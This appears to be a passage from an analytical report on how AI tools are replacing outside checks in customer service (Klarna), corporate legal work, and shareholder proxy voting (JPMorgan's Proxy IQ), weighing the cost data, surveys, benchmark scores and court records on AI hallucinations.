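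Klarna kept using AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). He said on the same call, "We continue to invest in this" (GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025)). The assistant now works in more than 25 markets, and customers can ask it for a human agent. On November 17, 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users a separate assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

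The 22% rise from 700 to 853 agents does not show that the assistant had improved, because it may have been answering the same kinds of questions from more people. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) reported 31% more active customers than a year earlier, partly because Klarna had absorbed the users of another app.

### How Klarna noticed the problem

Siemiatkowski gave no figure for the fall in quality. Fortune reports that some customers complained about the lack of human support. Managers may also have heard the problem themselves, since Klarna says that Siemiatkowski and other senior managers listened to recordings of customers and joined calls every week from the beginning of 2025. By his account to Reuters, the correction began around March, so the recordings may have influenced it, but the timing doesn't prove that they did.

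If they did, the managers learned something that the launch measures had missed. An average satisfaction score can stay high while a small group of customers, such as those disputing a debt for goods that never arrived, has a terrible time. A survey also leaves out the views of customers who don't answer it.

The assistant's answers may not have been the main problem. Siemiatkowski blamed focusing too much on cost and promised to invest in human support. Customers may have found it too hard to reach an agent, or the agents may have been poor because Klarna had chosen its vendors on price. Better answers from the assistant would not have fixed either problem.

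The contract checks on the remaining agents continue, but they no longer cover the chats the assistant took over. For those chats Klarna, like Ostler, has no vendor to blame for a wrong answer and has to find fault with its own product.

Customers can complain whether an AI or a person answered them. Klarna sorts complaints by cause and compiles monthly reports on them. In the EU it refers dissatisfied customers to a consumer ombudsman, which is a commissioned check because Klarna appoints the ombudsman. Customers can also go to outside dispute bodies, and Sweden's financial regulator supervises Klarna as a bank. A tribunal can hold a company to what its chatbot said, as one did with Air Canada. But these checks depend mostly on customers who know they were misinformed and care enough to pursue it, and someone who wrongly paid a $7 fee probably won't pursue it.

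### What an outsider can verify

| Measure | Who produces it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chats the assistant handled | Klarna | Nothing without access to Klarna's systems |
| Number of agents it replaced | Klarna | Vendors' invoices would help, but they are private |
| Satisfaction and repeat inquiries | Klarna, from surveys and records | Very little, because Klarna does not publish the underlying data |
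| Customer service and operations costs | Klarna, in its accounts | The yearly total, which auditors examine |
| Complaints to outside dispute bodies | The bodies that receive them | Whatever each body publishes |

The cost figures, which are the easiest to check, make the assistant's effect look less dramatic. Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, found in Klarna's share prospectus that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger fall, of $47 million, came before Klarna launched the assistant. An earlier AI tool that helped human agents may have contributed to that fall, as may ordinary cost-cutting. The fall of $37 million in 2024 is close to the $40 million that Klarna predicted, but costs were already falling and might have kept falling without the assistant.

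Klarna's spending on customer service and operations has since risen. It was $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, 14% more than a year earlier, while active customers increased by 8% (Klarna, 2026). More human agents could explain some of the increase, but so could exchange rates or other operations in the same accounting line. Revenue grew by 27%, so these costs fell as a share of revenue.

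None of these figures shows whether customers got the right answer. A company can halve what it spends on customer service by answering questions more efficiently or by making people give up. Klarna already asks customers whether it solved their problem, so it could publish the share who say yes, broken down by type of question and by whether the assistant or a human agent handled it. An auditor could then check the figures. The sustainability statement in Klarna's annual report describes these surveys, and an auditor has provided limited assurance on the statement, but the chapter on customers gives no scores. The highlights of the third-quarter results that Klarna (2026) published on November 17 cover sales, profits, credit losses and customer numbers, but not service quality.

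### Outsourcing in the Philippines and India

Klarna's 700 agents are a tiny part of the outsourcing industry. The Philippines, the largest centre for outsourced phone work, had about 1.9 million outsourcing workers at the end of 2025 and earned roughly $40 billion from outsourcing exports that year, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). The industry's association expects $42.3 billion in export revenue and 1.96 million workers by the end of 2026, an increase of about 60,000 jobs, or about 85 times the number of agents Klarna said it no longer needed.

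These figures come from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, which has an interest in making the industry look healthy, so its bad news is more believable. In 2022 it was aiming for $59 billion in revenue and 2.5 million jobs by 2028. It now expects $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion and 1.85 million to 2.14 million jobs. Its president, Jack Madrid, attributed the cut partly to AI, and also to changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries. A few large customers could also affect the totals, such as Meta, which is replacing vendors that moderate its content.

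India's outsourcing industry is larger, but much of its revenue comes from software and other IT services, so its totals are less informative about call centres.

Low wages for outsourced agents may explain why more companies have not followed Klarna. Klarna's estimate of $40 million for 700 agents comes to about $57,000 an agent, while Philippine outsourcing companies earn about $21,000 per worker. The two figures measure different things, but Klarna's agents probably were more expensive, because it serves many European countries and would have needed agents who spoke their languages, often in places with higher wages. A company that already sends its English-language calls to Manila would save less by replacing its agents with AI.

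The consultancy Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore human agents cost today. If a human agent resolves a problem for $2.50 and the assistant costs $3, the assistant cannot pay off at any volume. Cheaper models could easily prove the forecast wrong.

Outsourcing can grow while people do less of the work, because vendors can use AI too. At the low end of the Philippine forecast for 2028, revenue would be about 8% higher than in 2025, with about 3% fewer workers. In that case, companies would still buy customer service under a contract with a vendor they could hold responsible, even if an AI system answered more of the calls.

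## Corporate legal work: little sign yet of a move in-house

Researchers have already looked for insourcing in corporate legal work, which includes contract review, the work Ostler gave to its agent. The largest American law firms charge more than $1,000 an hour, and AI is good at reading and drafting documents. So if agents were quickly moving office work into companies, the shift should show up early in legal work.

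Zhang and colleagues, whose threshold formula gave Ostler its break-even volume, examined three ways AI could move legal work. People could go to court without a lawyer, companies could do more of their own legal work, and companies could move work from expensive law firms to cheaper ones. The study found a sharp rise in people representing themselves, but no clear sign that companies were doing more of their own legal work. Work seemed to be shifting between law firms, but that shift began before generative AI.

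All three authors work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, and Yang led the development of the three micro1 tests that the study cites. The figures on courts, jobs and revenue come from other organisations, so the authors' employment at micro1 matters mostly when they attribute those figures to what AI cannot yet do.

### People who go to court alone

Someone with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, file without one or drop the claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $13,000 and wins 60% of the time. A person without a lawyer wins 30% of the time and does drafting work worth $8,000, which AI cuts to $4,000. The table shows the average value of each choice.

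| Value of the claim | With a lawyer | Alone, without AI | Alone, with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | −$1,000 | −$2,000 | $2,000 | Files alone instead of dropping the claim |
| $25,000 | $2,000 | −$500 | $3,500 | Files alone instead of hiring a lawyer |
| $50,000 | $17,000 | $7,000 | $11,000 | Still hires a lawyer |

Only the person with the $25,000 claim takes work away from a lawyer. The $20,000 claim is a new lawsuit, so self-representation can rise a lot without lawyers losing much work.

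Zhang and colleagues examined non-prisoner civil cases in 89 federal court districts. The share in which at least one party had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from fiscal 2005 to 2022, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. A new filing rule or a backlog in one district could affect this share, so the researchers compared it with prisoners' petitions in the same districts. Relative to those petitions, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The gap between the two groups had already been narrowing slowly, and adjusting for that trend reduces the estimated increase to 5.7 points.

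The pattern across types of case fits the idea that AI made drafting easier. In civil rights suits, which require a full written complaint, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% to 38%. In intellectual property suits, the share barely changed. But prisoners are an imperfect comparison group, because about nine in ten already had no lawyer and that share could hardly have risen. Most of the increase came in 2025 alone, and something other than AI may have contributed to it.

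Lawyers did not lose business overall. Cases in which every party had a lawyer grew by 21% between 2022 and 2025, and households' real spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its earlier trend. People who file without a lawyer still have an important outside check, because a judge and an opponent read what they file.

### Lawyers on company payrolls

Zhang and colleagues used census surveys from 42 states to check whether companies were moving legal work in-house. Among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, before generative AI, and then barely changed, reaching 29.0% in 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers, though that comparison counted AI use anywhere in the business, not just in the legal department.

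What Ostler did could easily be absent from these figures. Its own lawyers already tested the vendor's reviews, and the same people could supervise an agent that does a thousand reviews a year. Ostler would have insourced all of that work without hiring anyone. The vendor's reviewers may not have been lawyers, in which case their jobs would never have appeared in the data. The figures also end in 2024, when few companies had agents that could attempt this kind of work, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about agents.

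Law firms' revenue from business customers is more direct evidence on this question, because it falls when companies buy less from law firms, whoever does the work instead. Adjusted for prices, this revenue was 2% above its earlier trend in 2024 and 5.5% above it in 2025.

### What legal departments say and what they buy

Legal departments themselves report a large move in-house. In *New Research*, Pasternak (2026) describes a survey of 300 in-house legal professionals by Everlaw, which sells software for legal work. Of those surveyed, 54% said AI had already led them to send less work to law firms, and another 44% planned to start cutting back within a year. In *9 in 10 in-house legal teams move or consider moving work*, Taylor (2026) reports a survey by Axiom, which supplies companies with lawyers on flexible terms. Axiom surveyed 750 people who control legal budgets at companies with at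 least $1 billion in revenue. It found that 56% were moving work in-house and 89% were moving work to flexible talent or considering it.

In a third survey, by contrast, 47% of legal chiefs said in February 2026 that they relied on outside providers to handle increases in work and risk, up from 32% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026). One of the survey's two sponsors, FTI Consulting, is itself an outside provider. Each of these surveys found growing demand for something its sponsor sells, so none deserves much weight alone.

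CLOC (2026), an association for people who run legal departments, reported that 37% of 135 departments expected to spend more on outside lawyers, down from 58% the year before. In the same survey, 26% expected to spend less, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Some Clients See Law Firm Spend Drop, Just As AI Embeds* (2025). Only 32% expected to employ more lawyers, which is another reason to doubt that insourcing would show up in headcounts.

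Business spending on law firms rose above its trend between 2023 and 2025, even as legal departments reported or expected a move in-house. In 2023, two-thirds of those surveyed said they were bringing more work in-house, according to Legal Dive. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Chiefs Say Gen AI Will Allow Less Reliance on Law Firms* (2024) reported that 58% expected AI to make them rely less on outside providers. In 2025, 64% expected to rely less on law firms, according to Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*.

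Demand for law firms kept rising in 2026, and by August it was on pace for its strongest year since 2021, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). Thomson Reuters had warned legal departments of forecasts that demand would contract steeply by the middle of the year. Law firms' revenue grew by 12.4% in the first half of the year, according to Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026).

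The surveys and the law firms' figures can both be right if companies need more legal work. In the CLOC survey, 63% of departments reported a growing workload from regulation and 58% from cybersecurity. Suppose a company needed 1,000 hours of legal work last year and bought 800 of them. This year it needs 1,200 hours and buys 850. Its law firms have 6% more work, but their share has fallen from 80% to 71%. Nobody publishes the total hours that companies need, so companies could be moving work in-house in this way without it showing in the measured figures. Those figures do rule out a large net fall in the legal work that companies buy.

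### Moving work to cheaper law firms

The Am Law 100, the 100 law firms with the highest revenue in the United States, reported 13% more revenue in 2025. At the 50 of them that share data with Thomson Reuters, hours rose by only 0.1%, while rates rose by about 9%. Midsize firms, which are much cheaper, recorded about 5% more hours in the second half of the year.

Zhang and colleagues offer the explanation that AI makes cheap firms better and raises the average rate at expensive ones. Suppose an expensive firm bills 100 hours of difficult work at $1,200 an hour and 100 hours of routine work at $800, an average of $1,000. If half of the routine work moves to a cheaper firm that uses AI, the expensive firm's average rises to $1,067, although neither hourly rate has changed. The expensive firm may also raise its prices, because its remaining clients are those least likely to leave over money.

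The data fit this story but also others. Companies were moving work to cheaper firms long before ChatGPT, and average rates cannot show whether the price of the same work went up. The figures for 2026 fit it less well. The Thomson Reuters Institute (2026) found that demand at midsize firms lagged in the first quarter, and by the second quarter hours per lawyer were improving at the largest firms but still falling at midsize ones. If clients were still moving a lot of work to cheaper firms, midsize firms should have been busier.

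Switching to a cheaper law firm affects outside checks on the work much less than moving the work in-house would. A company that replaces a $1,000-an-hour firm with a $600-an-hour firm still has a contract, a bill to dispute and a lawyer it can sue.

### What legal agents can finish

Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies have kept buying outside legal work because AI cannot yet complete it reliably. They rely partly on a test from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which an agent works through realistic assignments using files and software. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, the best model in July 2026 met 93.6% of the individual criteria but met all of them on only 14.2% of tasks. Small failure rates add up over many criteria. On a hypothetical task with 30 criteria, a model with an independent 93.6% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only about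 14% of the time.

Agents have improved a great deal since the spring. Zhang and colleagues report that the best full-pass rate on Harvey's test rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27% by November 19, taking 29 minutes and costing $10.55 per task. On a separate test of legal research, the best full-pass rate rose from 48% in July to 55% in October.

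The newest models also hallucinate much less. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the paper behind the research test, cites a 2025 finding that commercial legal AI tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Artificial Analysis found that the best models produced only about three serious hallucinations per 100 tasks in a newer version of Harvey's test. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure the size of the improvement. An agent that rarely hallucinates can still leave out a dangerous clause, which is the error that would hurt Ostler.

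The test closest to Ostler's work is micro1's ContractBench, which scores models' contract reviews against experienced lawyers' criteria. On general agreements between a company and its supplier, the best models met 58% of the criteria, weighted by importance. The test, published in October, did not include Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2, and micro1 benefits if legal AI seems to need more testing. Still, Harvey's test points in the same direction.

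These scores probably explain some of the hesitation in 2026, but they are a weaker explanation for job figures that end in 2024. A company needs to know which outputs are wrong, but it doesn't need an agent that passes every criterion, since a law firm's draft would presumably fail some too. The agent's cost of $10.55 would buy about one minute of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour. If a lawyer has to spend an hour checking each output, nearly all the cost is in the checking, and the company will be tempted to save money there.

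### What a law firm adds

A company that buys legal work gets some protection it would not get from most other vendors. American lawyers have a professional duty to be competent, and a state authority can suspend or disbar those who are not. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies this duty to generative AI. According to Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, under the opinion, managers at law firms should set clear policies on the use of generative AI, and the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task.

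In-house lawyers have the same duties. If Ostler's lawyers read and approve the agent's reviews, they still answer to a public authority for the work, but if a purchasing manager runs the agent and signs the contract, no licensed lawyer is responsible for the review.

A client can also sue a law firm for malpractice, and most sizeable firms carry insurance against such claims. Ostler would have to prove that the firm was careless and that a competent review would have avoided the loss, which is often difficult. But the firm's insurer, like the old vendor's, has reason to ask how the firm supervises junior lawyers and AI.

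For some deals, a law firm also writes a formal opinion. Before a bank lends Ostler $10 million, it may want a signed letter from Ostler's law firm stating that Ostler has the power to borrow and that the loan agreement binds it. The bank relies on the letter and may be able to sue the firm if the firm was careless. A lawyer therefore has to examine the documents before signing, no matter how much of the drafting an agent did. Banks accept some opinions from a borrower's in-house lawyers, but those lawyers work for the company whose promises are in question.

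Finally, a lawyer can refuse to do the work, and under American professional rules must stop acting for a client if continuing would mean breaking the law. An outside firm that withdraws loses one client among many, while an in-house lawyer who withdraws may lose their job. An agent may also decline a request, but the company can reword it or switch to another model, and nobody outside will hear about it.

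None of this makes a law firm fully independent. The client chooses and pays the firm, as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors, and a partner who depends on one large client has reason to avoid displeasing that client. The firm can also make the same mistakes with AI as anyone else.

### How courts catch invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge. The judge ordered copies, and the passenger's lawyers produced texts that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the court fined them $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because of false statements they made after the problem came up.

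*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

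The lawyers' own checks had failed in these cases, and some of the lawyers were using products made for their profession. The errors came out because an opponent gains by discrediting a brief and a judge must decide whether to rely on it. People who decide cases have been caught making such errors too. According to Charlotin, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

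Courts often order whoever filed the invented material to pay. Among the 158 American entries that involved a lawyer and recorded a sum of more than $1, the median was $3,000, and the largest, which included the other side's legal fees, was about $110,000. Courts have also suspended lawyers and struck out briefs, which can hurt a client who did nothing wrong. Opponents and judges spend time looking for cases that don't exist. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite are real, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

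The counts don't measure how well this works, because nobody knows how many filings with invented cases judges and opponents missed. Some of the growth may also come from judges looking harder.

### A contract has no such reader

Suppose Ostler's agent reviews a supplier's draft and misses clause 14, which lets the supplier raise its price at will. The supplier's lawyers will read the contract too, but they wrote the clause and have no reason to point it out. If the agent had inserted a term that hurt the supplier, its lawyers would have objected the same day. The other side of a contract therefore corrects only the errors that favour Ostler.

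An invented case is also easier to catch than a missed clause. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up the citation and see that the case doesn't exist. A contract review that misses a clause looks complete, and finding the omission means rereading the whole contract.

If Ostler had hired a law firm, the firm could have been liable for the omission, and Ostler's own lawyers would have had good reason to test the work they were paying for. No court would have checked the contract in either case, since courts don't read contracts when the parties sign them. With the agent, the next careful reader may be the supplier's finance department, three years later, looking for a way to raise prices. If Ostler goes to court, the judge will probably consider what clause 14 says, not who failed to notice it.

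## JPMorgan's shareholder votes: an in-house AI tool in place of proxy advisers

In January 2026 the asset-management arm of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, stopped taking outside firms' advice on shareholder votes at American companies and began using its own AI tool, Proxy IQ. A second lawyer can prove that a contract review missed a clause, but shareholder votes are harder to check because well-informed people often disagree about how to vote.

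Listed companies hold a shareholder meeting at least once a year, where each share usually carries one vote. Shareholders elect directors and cast a non-binding vote on executives' pay, known as say-on-pay. They may also vote on mergers and on proposals from other shareholders, such as a request for a report on carbon emissions. Few shareholders attend, and most let somebody else cast their votes as a proxy, so the process is called proxy voting. When people save through a fund, the fund's manager usually decides how to vote the shares it owns.

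### What proxy advisers sell

A manager with shares in 3,000 companies might have to cast 30,000 votes a year, and most of the shareholder meetings take place in the spring. If 2,000 votes fall in one week and ten analysts share them, each analyst has 12 minutes per vote, including time to read the company's filings.

Proxy advisers sell research and voting recommendations to many asset managers, and they run systems that submit the votes. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, had about 97% of the American market in 2024, according to figures that Banking Dive cites.

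Regulation helped proxy advisers grow. Brian Daly, who runs the division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that oversees fund managers, described how in a speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026). In 1988 the Department of Labor declared that pension managers must vote shares solely for the benefit of the plan's members. The SEC adopted a similar principle in 2003. Over time nearly all managers concluded that they should vote on everything, and buying advice was the cheapest way to do that.

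The SEC's staff gave managers another reason to buy proxy advice. In no-action letters, which tell a company that the staff will not recommend action against it for a particular practice, they indicated that a manager could address its own conflict of interest by following a proxy adviser's recommendation. Suppose Ostler Pumps were a listed company, and a bank was advising it on a takeover while the bank's fund arm owned Ostler shares. The fund arm might hesitate to oppose the chief executive's pay. If it followed an outside adviser's recommendation, it could show that the bank's fees had not decided the vote.

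The adviser was therefore a commissioned check as well as a supplier. The manager chose and paid the adviser, but an adviser that sold the same recommendation to many managers could not easily change it to suit one of them. That protection was weaker when a manager paid for recommendations based on its own voting policy. The SEC's staff have since withdrawn the letters. Daly said the SEC had been too slow to step in when managers began outsourcing ordinary votes as well as those in which they had a conflict of interest.

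### What JPMorgan changed

JPMorgan dropped proxy advisers in stages. In his 2024 letter to shareholders, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the asset-management arm would give portfolio managers a larger role in voting and outside advisers a smaller one. The arm planned to remove the advisers' recommendations from its voting systems by the end of that year but could still use their research. In January 2026 it announced in a memo that it no longer needed their data or recommendations for American companies, and a spokesperson told Banking Dive that it would complete the switch by the end of March.

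Large investors often override proxy advisers' recommendations, as the law firm Cooley points out in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, but they rarely stop using the advisers' research altogether.

Proxy IQ gathers and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). People still make the decisions, at least formally. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026) put an employee called a proxy administrator in charge of voting in each region. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance unless staff override them. Staff judge other matters case by case, including executive pay and environmental proposals. The administrator can pass a difficult vote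 to the portfolio managers, and then to a committee of senior staff from the investment, legal, compliance and risk departments. Portfolio managers can also vote the same company's shares differently for different clients.

A comparison with J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2024) shows how much of the outside help has gone.

| Part of the process | April 2024 | April 2026 |
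|---|---|---|
| Research on American companies | Staff may read outside research | Staff read only in-house research |
| Research on other companies | Staff may read outside research | Staff may read outside research |
| Submitting the votes | Outside services may help | Outside services submit votes for all companies |
| Votes with a serious conflict of interest | JPMorgan may hand them to an independent third party | JPMorgan may hand them to an independent third party |

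JPMorgan said in a memo that it had managed to "fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" for American votes. That is true of the research and advice behind votes it decides itself. But under the 2026 guidelines, an outside service may still decide other votes, including some on shares held only by index funds, which copy a market index instead of picking companies.

The guidelines' description of the voting process does not mention Proxy IQ or AI. JPMorgan has not disclosed which AI model the tool uses, how often it misreads a filing, how often staff reject its recommendations, or whether some votes are cast without anyone reading the documents. If Proxy IQ mistook a one-time share award for annual pay, a portfolio manager who also had an ISS report on the company might notice the discrepancy. Without that report, someone would have to check the filing to catch the error.

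In an article in the pensions magazine IPE, Rob Hardy, a former head of investment stewardship at JPMorgan's asset-management arm, recommends that clients ask managers that use AI which votes are automatic, which ones a person always reviews and what prompts a review of an unusual proposal. Hardy thinks AI could help with routine votes, but worries that managers will use it as an excuse to cut their stewardship teams. He notes that cost was also why managers turned to proxy advisers.

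### Politics as well as technology

JPMorgan's memo credited AI with making the advisers unnecessary, but the bank had other reasons to leave them. Dimon had called them "incompetent" and said they "should be gone and dead and done with", as quoted in NLPC's *JPMorgan Chase Dumps Proxy Advisers, a Win for Conservative Shareholders*. On December 11, 2025, less than a month before the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order that accused ISS and Glass Lewis of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" and directed federal agencies to review the rules on proxy advice. Republican officials in Texas and Florida were already investigating the two firms over their support for environmental, social and governance (ESG) policies and diversity programmes. Texas had also passed a law against them, which a federal judge temporarily blocked.

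Pressure on the advisers has continued. The Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it said it would not take action against ISS, and raised "significant competition concerns" about the market, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. The advisers have also changed their products. ISS used to generally recommend voting for certain climate and diversity proposals, but now judges them case by case. Glass Lewis plans to stop publishing its policy guidelines in 2027.

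Wells Fargo's wealth and investment division also left ISS in January and moved to what IPE describes as an internal voting system. Dimon had announced a smaller role for the advisers almost two years before Proxy IQ, so AI probably made it easier for JPMorgan to leave but was not its original reason for wanting to.

### The case against the advisers

Companies have complained for years that proxy advisers make factual mistakes and leave little time to correct them. Will Goodwin, a co-founder of Tumelo, which sells a rival AI research tool, told IPE that asset managers also sometimes receive research only days before a meeting.

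Two firms dominate the proxy advice market, so a mistake by one can also affect many managers' votes. If every manager built its own tool, a mistake in one would affect only that manager's clients. But tools that ran on the same AI model could still make correlated errors.

ISS has a conflict of interest of its own, because it sells governance advice to some of the companies whose shareholder votes it advises on. A company might reasonably think that buying the advice would help it get a favorable recommendation, even if ISS keeps the two businesses apart.

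Daly objects that proxy advisers can influence companies without owning shares, and that their recommendations can in effect become industry-wide rules. The voting results suggest real but limited influence. In Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), which covers about 3,000 American companies, say-on-pay votes averaged 94.4% support when ISS was in favour and 73.5%, still a large majority, when it was against. Some of that gap would exist without ISS, because shareholders can dislike an excessive pay package for the same reasons ISS does.

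### A bank that votes on its own clients

JPMorgan has more reason than ISS to care about a company's share price, because its fees rise and fall with the value of its clients' investments. But the bank may have much more to gain from the company's management. Suppose its funds hold $500 million of Ostler's shares and charge 0.4% a year, or $2 million. If a bad vote lowers Ostler's value by 1%, JPMorgan loses about $20,000 a year in fees, while its clients lose $5 million. JPMorgan's investment bank might hope to earn $10 million by advising Ostler on its next takeover.

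JPMorgan acknowledges this problem in its guidelines, which list potentially serious conflicts, such as votes involving a client, an important supplier, JPMorgan's own shares or a deal the bank is advising on. Sales staff may not take part in voting decisions. When the proxy administrator identifies a possible serious conflict, the committee decides whether it is one and how to handle it. The committee can remove staff from the decision, follow a guideline that already fixes the vote or send the vote to an independent third party.

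As an exception, when the bank is advising on the matter up for a vote, the asset managers can ask the committee to let them vote against the proposal instead of sending the vote outside the firm. In 2024 the exception covered deals on which the bank was the investment banker or had given a formal opinion that the price was fair. Voting against such a deal would normally hurt the bank's interests, so there was little reason to suspect bias. The 2026 version also covers cases where the bank is helping a company resist activist investors. If the activists made the proposal, voting against it would help the bank's client. The committee has to review each request and consider further conflicts, but its members work for JPMorgan.

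JPMorgan can therefore still get an outside decision on votes that its staff recognise as conflicted. But it has given up the outside opinion on thousands of ordinary votes at American companies, where a client relationship could influence somebody without anyone reporting it. When a portfolio manager backed an extravagant pay package, there used to be an independent report on file that might have argued against it. The manager could vote against the report's advice, but a colleague or an SEC examiner could then ask why.

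In *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (2026), Richard Torrenzano, who runs a communications firm, makes the broader accusation that JPMorgan may be replacing the old gatekeepers with itself. That seems exaggerated, because JPMorgan votes on behalf of its own clients, whereas ISS became powerful by advising managers across the industry. The accusation would be much stronger if other managers began to buy Proxy IQ's recommendations.

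### The 2026 voting season

The year's changes mostly reduced the number of votes, though some observers had expected them to transform the results. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) counts 331 shareholder proposals on governance and sustainability that went to a vote in the year to June, 34% fewer than the year before. The SEC had stopped giving its view on whether companies could leave proposals off the ballot, which probably contributed more to the drop than anything JPMorgan did.

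Average support for these proposals fell from 24.8% to 22.6%. But a growing share came from conservative activists who oppose ESG policies, and their proposals won only 2.2% on average. Support for the rest held steady at 28.0%. The two groups account for the overall figure:

0.79 × 28.0% + 0.21 × 2.2% = 22.6%.

NLPC, a conservative group that files such proposals, had called JPMorgan's decision a "tailwind" for activists like itself. With support at 2.2%, those activists have not benefited much so far.

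Other counts also show no large change. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%, according to data from Broadridge, a company that handles proxy votes. Broadridge and Morningstar count different sets of proposals, so their totals may differ. Directors won 95.4% support on average in Cooley's figures, and support in say-on-pay votes averaged 92%, slightly more than in 2025.

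None of these averages could show the effect of Proxy IQ. Suppose JPMorgan's funds cast 2% of the votes at a typical company, and the tool made them 10 percentage points less likely to support a proposal. Average support would fall by 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the effects of everything else that changed in 2026.

### What JPMorgan's public votes could reveal

American funds have to publish every vote they cast in a yearly filing, Form N-PX, due by the end of August. For other clients' accounts, large managers have to report only their votes on executive pay. These filings are the main outside check left on JPMorgan's ordinary votes, because anyone can read them and JPMorgan has to publish them whether its advice comes from ISS or Proxy IQ.

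Campaigners already use these filings. In *Review and report of ESG proxy voting at JPMORGANASSET MANAGEMENT*, posted on a platform run by an investor network, critics used them to show that JPMorgan backed only 15 of 65 climate proposals in 2023. *The Accountability Gap* (2026), from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, compares managers' votes on 27 pay packages that shareholders rejected in 2026. One, worth $821 million, was for the chief executive of Welltower, a property company, and 81% of shareholders opposed it. Vanguard supported 17 of the 25 rejected packages it voted on, and Goldman Sachs supported 19 of 24.

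That comparison makes a manager look bad for disagreeing with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. It also covers only packages that failed, so it leaves out any that a manager rightly opposed but other shareholders approved. Still, the filings let outsiders ask Goldman Sachs to explain 19 specific votes.

No published study isolates the effect of Proxy IQ on JPMorgan's votes. Simply comparing its votes in 2025 and 2026 would not isolate that effect, because asset managers' voting was already changing. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that one group of American managers raised its average support for management's resolutions from 83.5% in 2023 to 91.9% in 2025. A better study would compare JPMorgan with other managers voting on the same resolutions, much as economists detected biased risk estimates by comparing banks that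 shared a loan. It could also compare JPMorgan's votes in the United States with its votes elsewhere, where staff may still read outside research.

The same method could test whether JPMorgan favours the bank's clients. Suppose that in 2025 it supported 92% of pay packages at client companies and 90% at others, and that in 2026 the figures were 97% and 91%. The gap would have grown from 2 percentage points to 6. If other managers' votes at the same companies showed no such change, that would be a reason to ask JPMorgan for an explanation. Researchers could identify many of the clients from public documents about mergers and share sales, though they would miss some relationships.

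Even a good study could not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of losing outside research, because JPMorgan made both changes at the same time. The filings also list votes without the reasons for them. A vote for an excessive pay package looks the same whether Proxy IQ misread the company's filing, a portfolio manager liked the chief executive, or careful analysis by both supported the package.

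### The SEC's new guidance

In early December 2026 the SEC published its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which says managers may abstain from all votes or vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. They must fully disclose the arrangement and get the client's informed consent. The guidance is aimed especially at index funds and other strategies that follow fixed rules.

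The guidance also covers ways of voting that take the decision away from the manager, as Almazora (2026) explains in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*. Under mirror voting, a fund copies the proportions of other shareholders' votes. If they split 70 to 30 in favour of a pay package, a fund with 1,000 shares casts 700 for it and 300 against. Under pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or choose a voting policy, and the manager divides the votes accordingly.

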